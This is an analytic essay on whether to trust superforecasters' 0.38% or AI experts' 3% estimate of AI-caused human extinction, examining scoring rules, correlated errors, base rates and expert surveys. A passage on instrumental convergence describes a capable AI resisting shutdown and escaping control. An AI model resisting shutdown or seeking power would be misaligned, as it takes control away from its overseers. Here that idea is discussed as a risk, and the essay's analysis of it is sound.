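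On nuclear weapons, the specialists were clearly more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for the non-specialists (the scale runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better). On borders, the two groups scored about the same, with 0.097 for the specialists and 0.092 for the non-specialists. The commentary *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2024) shows that the nuclear specialists had on average given Pakistan a 71% chance of going nuclear within 25 years and North Korea 72%, while the non-specialists gave 51% and 52%. The specialists also gave lower probabilities to most of the countries that never went nuclear. Their advantage was larger for longer-range forecasts. On a measure of how well forecasts separate events from non-events, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the specialists' score fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while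 the non-specialists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89.

In the best evidence on long-range forecasting, specialists were more accurate than generalists about the spread of nuclear weapons and about equally accurate on border changes. This also counts against the suspicion that specialists always exaggerate the danger they study, since both groups overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons but the specialists did so less. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helps where events have regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. A country needs certain materials, money and motives to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

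This was a tiny study, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the specialists' win may be a fluke. None of the generalists were superforecasters, and nobody has yet scored superforecasters on 25-year forecasts. The study also couldn't have captured a dispute like the one over AI, because forecasters could answer only in steps of 10% and were told to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. Forecasts of 0.38% and 3% would both have been recorded as zero.

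As a substitute for a long-range record, the XPT used intersubjective accuracy, which measures how well forecasters predict other participants' forecasts. Those who scored best on it gave low estimates. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, which is below even the superforecasters' overall median, but this group was just five people. Superforecasters also outscored experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may simply mean that they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts.

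### Why good scores say little about 0.38% and 3%

Even if superforecasters' accuracy did last for decades, we couldn't use their scores to decide whether to believe 0.38% rather than 3%, because ordinary scoring methods give two small probabilities nearly the same score.

A forecaster could earn an excellent overall Brier score while being badly wrong about every rare event they were asked about. If a class of events happens 3% of the time, a forecaster who gives each one a 0.38% chance is wrong by a factor of about eight. On the scale from 0 to 1, this error adds an average of (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, to the Brier score for each question. Saying 60% when the true probability is 70% adds 0.01, about fifteen times as much.

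The likelihood ratio supports the same conclusion, since reaching 2100 without extinction from AI would favour the superforecasters' figure by a factor of only 1.03. The years in between can't be counted as separate successes, because both forecasts cover the whole period. Reaching 2050 safely would favour the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.01, which the 1.03 already includes.

Small ratios can add up over many separate cases. If one group gave a probability of 0.38% and the other 3% to each of a hundred independent events, the results would favour one group or the other as follows.

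| Events that happen, out of 100 | Odds | In favour of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 to 1 | the group that said 0.38% |
| 1 | 1.8 to 1 | the group that said 0.38% |
| 2 | 4.6 to 1 | the group that said 3% |
| 3 | 37 to 1 | the group that said 3% |

If a hundred forecast events all failed to occur, an undecided reader's confidence in the lower figure would rise from 50% to about 93%. No such series can exist for human extinction, because the first extinction would end it. Researchers could build one from other improbable events, such as coups in stable countries. That would show whether superforecasters' small probabilities are accurate in general, but not whether they are accurate about AI.

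The table also shows how much a single event can change forecasters' scores. In 1997, Tetlock's nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 5% to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. No one used one, so the specialists got the better score. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in that decade, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. Until a catastrophe happens, people who give it a low probability will look like the better forecasters, whether they were right or lucky. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score for such questions, because it penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. That would encourage more care, but it can't show who is right before the event.

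### Is an imperfect record better than none?

Defenders of the superforecasters can accept all of this and still reply that there is even less evidence of the AI experts' accuracy, since they weren't chosen for how well they predict. IFP's article argues that forecasters need a public record to gain any credibility, so outsiders can identify the best ones, while the best expert in a field is hard for an outsider to identify. The choice may then be between a top forecaster and an average expert, even if the top expert would be more accurate than either.

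For a layperson who knows nothing else about the two groups, this is a reason to lean towards the superforecasters, but not very far. On scored questions, their lead over experts seems to be between zero and about 10%. If all of that lead carried over to AI extinction, it would support giving their estimate somewhat more than half the weight, but it wouldn't come close to justifying ignoring the experts' 3%. "Imperfect" also understates the problems with the record, which contains no scored forecasts beyond a few years and provides almost no evidence about accuracy on probabilities this small.

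Some computer programs also have strong short-run forecasting records. On ForecastBench, a test run by FRI, answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100. Harford reported in October 2026 that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best specialised AI forecasters 68.8. The comparison is rough, because the humans answered their questions in 2024 and the programs answered different ones. Still, someone who defers to superforecasters about extinction purely because of their scores should be willing to defer to those programs almost as much. Anyone who hesitates must think something besides the score matters, such as whether the forecaster understands the subject.

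In the infectious-disease study, experts who also had forecasting experience were the most accurate group. A layperson would ideally want AI forecasts from people with the same combination, but one of the XPT's two medians comes from people chosen for their forecasting and the other from people chosen for their knowledge of the field.

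## Independence and the use of base rates as reasons to trust superforecasters

A layperson could prefer the superforecasters because of two arguments that don't depend on their scores or on each other. One is that they came to AI from outside and had little stake in the answer, while many of the experts had read the same books, moved in the same circles and built careers on the subject. The other is that superforecasters habitually start from how often similar things have happened, which protects them from being carried away by a good story.

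### How many independent opinions are there?

The argument from independence needs two premises: that superforecasters' errors are less alike than the AI experts' errors, and that a group whose errors are less alike gives a more reliable median. The second is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and call the average correlation between any two people's errors r. If r is 0, one person's error reveals nothing about another's. If r is 1, everybody makes the same mistake. The average of the n forecasts is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

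n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides no more information than a smaller set of independent ones, sometimes a much smaller one. The table applies their formula to groups as large as the XPT's.

| Average correlation between errors (r) | 89 superforecasters count as | 30 AI experts count as |
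|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The superforecasters' greater numbers therefore hardly matter, because a group of any size counts for at most 1/r independent forecasters. A difference in r between the groups would matter. If r were 0.3 for the superforecasters and 0.6 for the experts, the superforecasters would count as about 3.2 independent people and the experts as about 1.6. A reader who thought the individuals in both groups equally accurate would then give the superforecasters' figure about twice the weight. Swapping the two values would give the experts the advantage instead.

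These values are assumptions, because estimating r requires many questions with known answers, and there are none for human extinction. The formula also describes averages, whereas the XPT figures are medians, so it would be a rough guide even if r were known.

### Who shares what with whom

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This is the best-known evidence that the experts had more in common with one another than the superforecasters did. The 42% figure covers all 80 experts, including those on climate and nuclear weapons, so the share among the AI experts could be higher or lower.

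Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris an example of how a shared source can shape forecasts. In an online argument during the tournament, an expert based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within about a century at 10%. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. The reply was partly fair, because ten experts who start from Ord's number and adjust it slightly add little to Ord's own opinion.

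But r measures shared errors, and people can share a source without sharing an error. For example, astronomers who use the same star catalogue agree because the catalogue is right. The experts in the XPT also disagreed widely. When FRI sorted them by how well they predicted other people's forecasts, the best fifth put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1% and the worst fifth put it at 32%. A group copying a single number would not vary this much, though the experts' estimates could still all have been too high.

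Superforecasters also have influences in common. They share an online forum, where Karger recruited some of them for the tournament, and they tend to approach questions in the same way. On all four resolved AI benchmarks, they gave the actual results low probabilities, lower than the experts did. Four related questions can't establish the value of r, but they show that superforecasters can be wrong together about AI. Meetup attendance makes it plausible that the experts were less independent than the superforecasters, but nobody has shown that they were.

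### Incentives and selection

Payments in the tournament probably didn't cause the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Karger explained that FRI paid nothing for participants' own long-run forecasts, which produced the 0.38% and 3% figures.

Outside the tournament, AI experts' jobs give them a reason to overstate the risk if they work on safety and to understate it if they build AI. Most superforecasters have no such job, which is a reason to trust them. But they do have a reputation for sober judgement, and a very low forecast of extinction can't damage it, because if extinction happened, nobody would be alive to criticise the forecast.

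Matt Clancy, who used both groups' forecasts to study the benefits and dangers of science, preferred the superforecasters partly because of who joins each group. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Clancy argues that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes are more likely to study them and become experts, while people who are too optimistic have no obvious reason to take up forecasting. Superforecasters who are too optimistic also find out when their forecasts fail, whereas experts may never learn that they are too pessimistic.

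Feedback is a weaker reason to trust superforecasters than it seems, because they get it on questions about the next year or two. Disasters are rare over such short periods, so a forecaster who underestimates their probability can score well for years.

Selection into the tournament could have raised or lowered either figure. Including the three superforecasters who told Karger that they declined because they thought the risks too small would have shifted the median by only a place or two in a list of 88. But their refusals suggest that others may have stayed away for the same reason without telling anyone, and the most worried experts may have been too busy to join.

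A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave the dropout rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who signed up and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so to arguments for extinction risk. Karger doubted that dropouts had distorted the final medians, since few participants changed their minds much, including those who left. That answers the concern about dropouts, but not about who signed up in the first place.

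### Signs of a general pessimism

Clancy also saw evidence of bias in the answers to an XPT question unrelated to AI. It asked for the probability that natural causes, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The third of participants most worried about AI said 0.14%, and the least worried third said 0.01%. Clancy concluded that one side must be systematically biased and thought it was more likely the pessimists.

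Karger also thought it possible that some people see civilisation as fragile and expect it to cope badly with any large shock. Even with asteroids, which arrive at a rate that has nothing to do with society, the number of people who starve afterwards depends on how well governments and farms recover. Karger thought one could not tell from the data whether these people really believed civilisation was fragile or were just gloomy.

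Clancy's result about worried participants also doesn't show that the experts as a group were too pessimistic. If the experts were generally too pessimistic, they should have given higher figures for natural extinction than the superforecasters did, but the two groups' medians were almost the same. The result is a better reason to distrust the participants with the highest AI forecasts than to distrust the experts' median.

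Clancy also cites a small test of specialists' forecasts, from a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman. Futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 expected attacks, and the lower ends to 1.23. Clancy counts one attack. This is only weak evidence that specialists overstate threats, because if attacks occur independently at the rate the midpoints imply, about a quarter of such decades would see one attack or none. In Tetlock's study of nuclear proliferation, however, specialists overestimated the spread of weapons less than generalists did.

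### What predicting other people's forecasts can reveal

The participants with the highest intersubjective accuracy, meaning those who best predicted other people's forecasts, gave the lowest estimates of extinction risk. Among superforecasters, the most accurate fifth by this measure put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the corresponding figures were 1.1% and 32%. Karger and colleagues reported in 2025 that the strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated other people's forecasts of it.

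Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why predicting other people's answers might be connected to finding the truth. Suppose every forecaster studies a question and forms an honest but imperfect estimate, with errors independent of everyone else's. A forecaster with no other information should then expect the others' average estimate to match his or her own. The forecaster's best prediction of the others' answers is therefore also his or her best estimate of the truth, so a prize for predicting those answers encourages people to work out the correct one.

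They tested this on 1,284 members of the public, who in June 2021 forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. A random third could win money for coming close to the real results, another third could win money for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the rest were told they would not be scored. On the main measure, the first two groups did about equally well, and both beat the unscored group. On a second measure, which accounted for the whole range each person gave, the group predicting the superforecasters' forecasts did slightly worse than the group predicting the real results.

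The experiment shows that when a panel is good at a subject, trying to predict its judgments is a reasonable substitute for trying to predict the facts. Measures of how well people predict others also identify skilled forecasters almost as well as real results do, according to *the forecasting proficiency test*, a post on the blog Telling the Future. Both findings come from ordinary questions with answers that arrive soon.

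For AI extinction, this reasoning depends on whether most participants share an error, which is the point in dispute. If they did, the people who best predicted the others' answers would be those who expected the error. Karger and colleagues recognized this risk, and also the risk that forecasters would ignore knowledge their peers lacked. In response, they proposed choosing peers with strong records and using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a useful article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But an expert's understanding of AI is harder to pick up this way than an article.

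The scoring method alone can also favour low forecasts. Suppose two participants predict the superforecasters' median, which was 0.38%, by assuming that everyone agrees with them. One believes the risk is 0.001% and the other believes it is 10%. The first is wrong by a factor of 380 and the second by a factor of only 26, but in percentage points the first is off by about 0.4 and the second by 9.6. The 2021 paper proposed a score based on squared distance, which would make the second participant's penalty more than 600 times as large. Under this rule, low forecasters would tend to score well even if they didn't understand anyone else's arguments.

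People who predict their peers' answers well do not always hold more cautious views. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey on whether and when computers might have minds. Respondents who better predicted their own group's answers held similar views to other respondents on most questions, but they expected digital minds, once they existed, to multiply faster. The survey measured this skill with only two questions, so the result is tentative, but it counts against assuming that the XPT pattern holds generally.

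The most worried participants may have overestimated how much others shared their alarm because they spent their time among like-minded people, which would support the suspicion about shared sources. Their overestimates also give them a reason to ask why so many informed people disagree. But a median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest answers are. If an expert who said 32% should have said 10%, the experts' median for AI would still be 3%.

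The worried participants' forecasts were extreme only for the distant future, which could mean that their judgement was worse on questions no one could check. They did no worse than others on the questions that have resolved, which suggests that they weren't careless forecasters in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero. The worried participants could still have a bias confined to distant events, which short-run questions can't detect.

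### Starting from base rates

The second argument for trusting the superforecasters is their method. To predict whether a government will fall this year, a superforecaster first asks how often governments of that kind fall in a year, then adjusts for the particular case. That frequency is a base rate, and forecasters call starting from it the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the case, such as the prime minister's quarrels with the finance minister.

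Karger showed Rodriguez during their interview how knowing the base rate of a similar event can improve an estimate. Karger asked for the chance that a given American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. Karger then mentioned that about one in 300,000 die from lightning. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and revised the answer to one in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of around one in 50,000.

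Base rates mainly protect forecasters against expecting too much change. On the XPT's 38 resolved questions, individual superforecasters and experts did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. Both groups expected clean technologies to advance much faster than they did, and the experts were further off. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. An argument for extinction from AI that depends on many plausible steps makes the same kind of mistake more likely, because each step can sound convincing while the whole chain remains improbable.

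Base rates mislead when the process that produced them has changed, which may be why the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. The two simple rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that changed slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

People can also use a base rate as a substitute for thinking. In FRI's survey of the public, a list of rare events lowered the median estimate for AI extinction from 2% to one in 30 million. In a follow-up, Karger's team removed the least likely events from the list and found that several people chose the lowest probability still on it. These respondents may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. Taking a number from the list doesn't show that they had learned how often such events occur.

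Extinction has no past frequency to look up, so it is doubtful that much of the 0.38% came from base rates. In Hadshar's summary of the written arguments, most of the reasons for low estimates concern causes: killing everyone would be very difficult, people in remote places would survive, humans would defend themselves, and nobody would put AI in charge of critical systems. One of the few outside-view arguments was that predictions about advanced AI have a poor record. This fits poorly with the view of the reader who raised the dropout rates, who thought that the two sides mostly disagreed over whether to take the inside or the outside view.

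Those causal arguments may be sound, but superforecasters' skill with base rates is no reason to accept them. Even a forecaster who accepts 0.38% as a starting point would have to adjust it for what is known about AI in particular. Raising the estimate to 3% would require evidence about eight times as likely to turn up if AI were going to cause extinction as if it were not. Judging whether the evidence is that strong requires some understanding of how AI systems work and fail, which base rates don't provide.

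## Knowledge of AI as a reason to trust the experts

Developers train a large network on data, reward the outputs they want and then test what it does, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Whether the system could come to pursue aims they never intended, and whether they would notice in time to stop it, depends on the details of this process. AI experts know these details, unlike most superforecasters. The case for preferring the experts' 3% estimate is that this knowledge protects them from mistakes a generalist can't see.

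A forecaster who knows little about AI might mistakenly assume that people could always switch off an AI that misbehaved. Safety researchers argue that a capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. This is an example of what they call instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would all benefit from the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Companies may find ways around the problem, but a forecaster who has never heard of it will probably trust the off switch too much. Technical knowledge can also make people less worried. For example, an expert might recognise that a model made threats in a test only because researchers had told it to play a villain.

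Knowledge of AI is a reason to defer to the experts only if the probability of extinction depends heavily on technical facts and people who know those facts are better at estimating it.

### Larsen's four grounds for deference

Thomas Larsen, who works on AI risk, argues that superforecasters' views on the subject should barely change anyone's mind. Larsen gives four main grounds for deferring to people:

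1. They have a good record in the exact domain, because people who are sound on their own subject often have wild views on others.
2. Their field selects strongly for being right. Mathematicians qualify because others can check their proofs, while philosophers and sociologists qualify much less.
3. When one can follow their arguments, the arguments are consistently correct.
4. They are much more intelligent than the person deferring, and probably honest.

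Larsen thinks superforecasters meet none of these criteria on AI. They have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and they are selected much less strictly than mathematicians. The superforecasters Larsen had talked to were sensible but knew little about AI, and mostly argued from general points, such as that new technology rarely threatens extinction. Larsen sees no more reason to defer to them for their intelligence than to anyone with a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance test.

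Larsen admits having talked about AI with only a few superforecasters and knowing of no systematic forecasts by them of AI's real-world effects, such as revenue. A larger sample of their reasoning is public. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes how Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report on whether AI might seek power at humanity's expense. Each forecaster's probabilities are available, along with many of the written reviews. A layperson can read the reviews to see whether they answer the report's arguments, though this won't settle who is right.

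### Do the AI experts meet them?

The AI experts beat the superforecasters on the XPT's AI benchmark questions, but those were about test scores, and nobody has a forecasting record on extinction itself. Even on the easier question of when AI will match humans, experts have done badly. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, compared 95 predictions and found that the experts contradicted one another. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removes a reason to think that knowing about AI doesn't help, but it doesn't show that the experts' forecasts were good. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, still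 rated expert judgement on AI timelines as poor.

The largest survey of AI researchers gives further reason for doubt. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date moved to 2116, although the two questions are nearly equivalent. Grace and colleagues take such wording effects as evidence that the forecasts are inaccurate, and they know of no unusual forecasting skill among the respondents. They still count AI researchers among those best placed to make an informed guess.

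The AI experts don't clearly meet Larsen's other grounds for trusting experts either. AI research selects people for building systems that perform well, which others can check within months. Nobody can check whether their beliefs about extinction are accurate, so the field doesn't select for that accuracy. On Larsen's scale, research on the dangers of future systems is closer to philosophy than to mathematics.

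The worried experts' arguments have also failed to persuade sceptics who studied them closely. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the 22 participants in FRI's later project on AI risk spent about 50 to 100 hours on it and largely understood each other by the end, yet hardly converged. The sceptics may have been stubborn, but arguments as clearly correct as a proof should have persuaded more of them. And nothing suggests that AI experts are so much more intelligent than superforecasters that we should side with them for that reason alone.

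One person who replied to Larsen called part of the argument circular, since Larsen judges the superforecasters' reasoning by personal views about AI, then uses that judgement to dismiss their disagreement with those views. Larsen admitted to using personal views to dismiss theirs but denied that this was circular, because checking someone's arguments with one's own judgement is a proper way to decide whether to trust them. That is a fair answer from someone who knows the subject. But a sceptical superforecaster could apply the same test to the AI experts, find their arguments weak and dismiss them too, so a layperson watching both would learn only that they disagree.

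The same critic suggested starting from the superforecasters' view and moving towards people who have forecast AI better. Under this rule, the size of the move depends on how closely the questions they got right resemble the one at issue. A layperson can apply it without judging any technical argument. On extinction, it supports only a modest move towards the experts, because predicting a test score has little in common with predicting whether humanity survives.

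### Between geopolitics and chess

Another respondent to Larsen placed forecasting questions on a spectrum from geopolitics to chess. Nobody looking for the best chess move would ask superforecasters instead of grandmasters. On this view, expertise matters more as a question becomes more specialised and complex, and how soon the answer arrives is less important. The respondent couldn't say where long-range AI forecasts belong on the spectrum.

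They are hard to place because a forecast of extinction has several parts. Whether developers can control a system more capable than themselves is near the chess end. How governments will regulate AI and how fast companies will adopt it are closer to geopolitics, which most educated people know something about from the news. As Larsen's critic pointed out, nobody has a proven record across all of these. Whether an AI that had escaped control could kill everyone depends on biology, weapons and how well people would fight back, and most AI experts are amateurs in those subjects.

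In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 participants, some worried about AI risk and some sceptical, which future developments would change their minds most. The worried participants mostly chose developments in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics chose new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. An AI expert can say a lot about alignment and power-seeking, but much less about whether a new weapon could kill everyone.

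A layperson can therefore defer to the AI experts on one part of the question without accepting their overall figure. Leaving aside deliberate misuse, the risk can be treated as the product of three probabilities: that AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous this century, that people then lose control of it, and that everyone then dies. The experts' 3% is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, as it would be if the experts' probability were twice as high at each step (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). In that case, someone who followed the experts only on the loss of control, and the superforecasters on the rest, would arrive at 0.76%. Someone who also followed the experts on how powerful AI will become would arrive at about 1.5%.

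The groups probably disagreed more on some questions than on others. When FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, the gap between the groups' extinction forecasts narrowed only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens once AGI exists. The experts' knowledge of AI is a strong reason to move towards their figure if the groups mainly disagree about whether people could control AGI, but a weak one if they mainly disagree about whether an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone. The tournament's figures don't show which of these disagreements is larger.

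### Which AI experts?

People who count as AI experts have quite different kinds of knowledge. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted in *Forecasting (with) AI*, warned that expertise in nuclear engineering or AI doesn't make someone an expert in reasoning about human extinction.

Machine-learning researchers know how to design and train AI systems, but most don't study their long-term dangers. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, their median estimate was 5% for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years. The medians for academia and industry were the same. This suggests that the XPT experts' 3% estimate did not come only from a small circle of people already committed to reducing AI risk. The comparison is loose, though, because the survey's question included outcomes that people would survive, and only 15%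 of the researchers contacted took part.

AI safety researchers study how systems might escape control, so their knowledge is the most relevant to that part of the question. Their best-known estimates are very high. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 46% for Paul Christiano, more than 80% for Dan Hendrycks, more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. These figures differ in date and in their definition of disaster. The list is also made up of famous people, whom journalists and campaigners may quote partly because their numbers are striking, so it can't show what a typical safety researcher thinks.

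The heads of AI companies see the most advanced systems before outsiders do. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". People who admit that their product is dangerous are usually more believable than people who praise theirs. But a warning can also advertise how powerful the product is, or support a claim that a careful company should build it before a careless one does.

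Policy specialists are better placed to judge how governments and companies will respond. They were the largest group in an early round of LEAP, FRI's newer expert panel, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 5%. The estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts aimed at AI governance, are higher but provide almost no evidence about extinction. Those experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from each of 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk if current trends continue. But their examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a large enough financial crash would qualify.

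### Do people who know the safety research worry more?

If knowledge of AI improves forecasts, it matters whether the best-informed experts are more or less worried than the rest. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their familiarity with ideas from AI safety. The table gives their average agreement with four of the survey's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

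| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers gave very different answers from the other respondents but made up only 9% of the sample. Every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most came through the fellowship programme in which Field carried out the survey. About 10% of the people who received the survey by email responded.

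Most of the experts knew little about safety research. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) The less familiar people were with the idea, the more they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

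Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, the best-informed experts deserve more weight than the average expert, and superforecasters, who presumably know the research even less well, deserve less. But people who already find the danger plausible may also be more likely to read about it than people who find it silly, in which case their worry could explain their knowledge. Believers in astrology probably know more astrological terms than sceptics do, but this isn't evidence that astrology is true.

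Other results from the same survey make the first explanation less convincing. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field also had participants read a short passage, for most of them a warning about AI or technology in general, and their views hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but one might expect a clearer effect if ignorance were the main obstacle. The most worried participants also knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning, so each side could argue that the other lacks relevant knowledge.

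In the larger survey, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or severe loss of power, while those who had thought little about them gave 5%. Grace and colleagues offer the same two explanations. Thinking about a subject presumably improves predictions, but worried people also think about it more. Even if thinking caused the whole difference, it would have less than doubled the estimate. The paper also reports a wider gap, but those figures must contain an error. In that comparison, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little, but another table in the paper gives both groups a median of 5% on the same question.

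### When expert intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts with remarkably good intuitions. They set out to debate the subject and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable warning signs, and the expert must have had a long time to learn them, with quick and clear feedback. Experienced nurses can sense that a newborn has a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, because sick infants show reliable signs and the nurses soon learn whether they were right. Stock pickers can't develop a similar skill, because a share's price already reflects any useful public information.

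An AI researcher can meet both conditions in everyday work. Someone who predicts that a change in training will improve a model may find out within days whether they were right. But no one has had feedback on a prediction of human extinction. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they think it is normal in most professions. Auditors may be good at checking accounts and bad at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Experts often can't tell where their skill ends, because people can feel just as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one. An AI expert's confidence is therefore little evidence that their extinction forecast is right.

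The superforecasters don't meet the conditions either, since their feedback came from questions about the next year or so. Kahneman and Klein also say that nobody can be skilled at long-term political forecasting. They relied on Tetlock's first study of experts, and his later results suggest that this claim is too strong, since specialists on nuclear weapons did well at predicting which countries would acquire them within 25 years. That study was small, but it leaves open the possibility that specialists can foresee some distant dangers when the causes are regular enough.

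These conditions also apply only to intuitive judgements, which come to mind without deliberate reasoning. Hans Bethe's calculation about the first nuclear test didn't depend on intuition. Likewise, an AI expert who can show why a particular safety method would fail is offering an argument that other specialists can check. But turning several such arguments into a 3% chance of extinction still takes a lot of intuition. A layperson therefore has good reason to believe AI experts about which safety methods work, but much less reason to adopt their estimate of the probability of extinction.

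## Whether an unprecedented technology favours experts, generalists or neither

No one has yet seen an AI take control from humanity, so neither the superforecasters nor the AI experts have had a case to learn from. Some people think this favours the experts. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI that surpasses people at most things would be unlike anything before it.
2. A good record on ordinary questions, such as elections, is therefore little evidence of accuracy about such AI.
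3. Knowledge of how AI works does carry over to it.
4. The AI experts' estimate of extinction risk therefore deserves more weight than the superforecasters'.

Skill at forecasting elections plausibly fades as questions become stranger, but researchers don't know how quickly. Alexander (2026) treats this as a central problem for the field in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with FRI staff. Computer programs now match or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, and Alexander wants to learn how their accuracy declines on less ordinary ones. Such tests used to be slow and expensive, because a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars.

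### Does knowledge of AI carry over?

The claim that experts' knowledge carries over needs evidence too. AI experts learned what they know from systems that people could correct, retrain or switch off. They have theories about what a system would do if it could prevent this, but they haven't been able to test those theories on such a system.

If future AI will be so different that forecasting records on other subjects are useless, experience with today's models may also be a poor guide to it. The experts' experience is valuable if future AI will work much like today's models, but then AI is less unprecedented than the argument assumes.

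A future AI could differ greatly from today's models and still have more in common with them than with the events superforecasters usually predict, such as elections. AI-risk experts would then have an advantage in predicting its behaviour, but that advantage would shrink the more developers changed their methods before building it.

### Three sets of precedents

Every event is unprecedented in one sense, since no two elections, for example, are the same. Forecasters deal with this by choosing a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to be informative. To do the same for AI, they need to decide which past cases, if any, are similar enough.

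Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several such classes for the risk that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years. The table shows three of them, and its last two columns give the likelihood ratio needed to move from the class's average to each group's median in the XPT. "For" means evidence that extinction will happen, and "against" means evidence that it won't.

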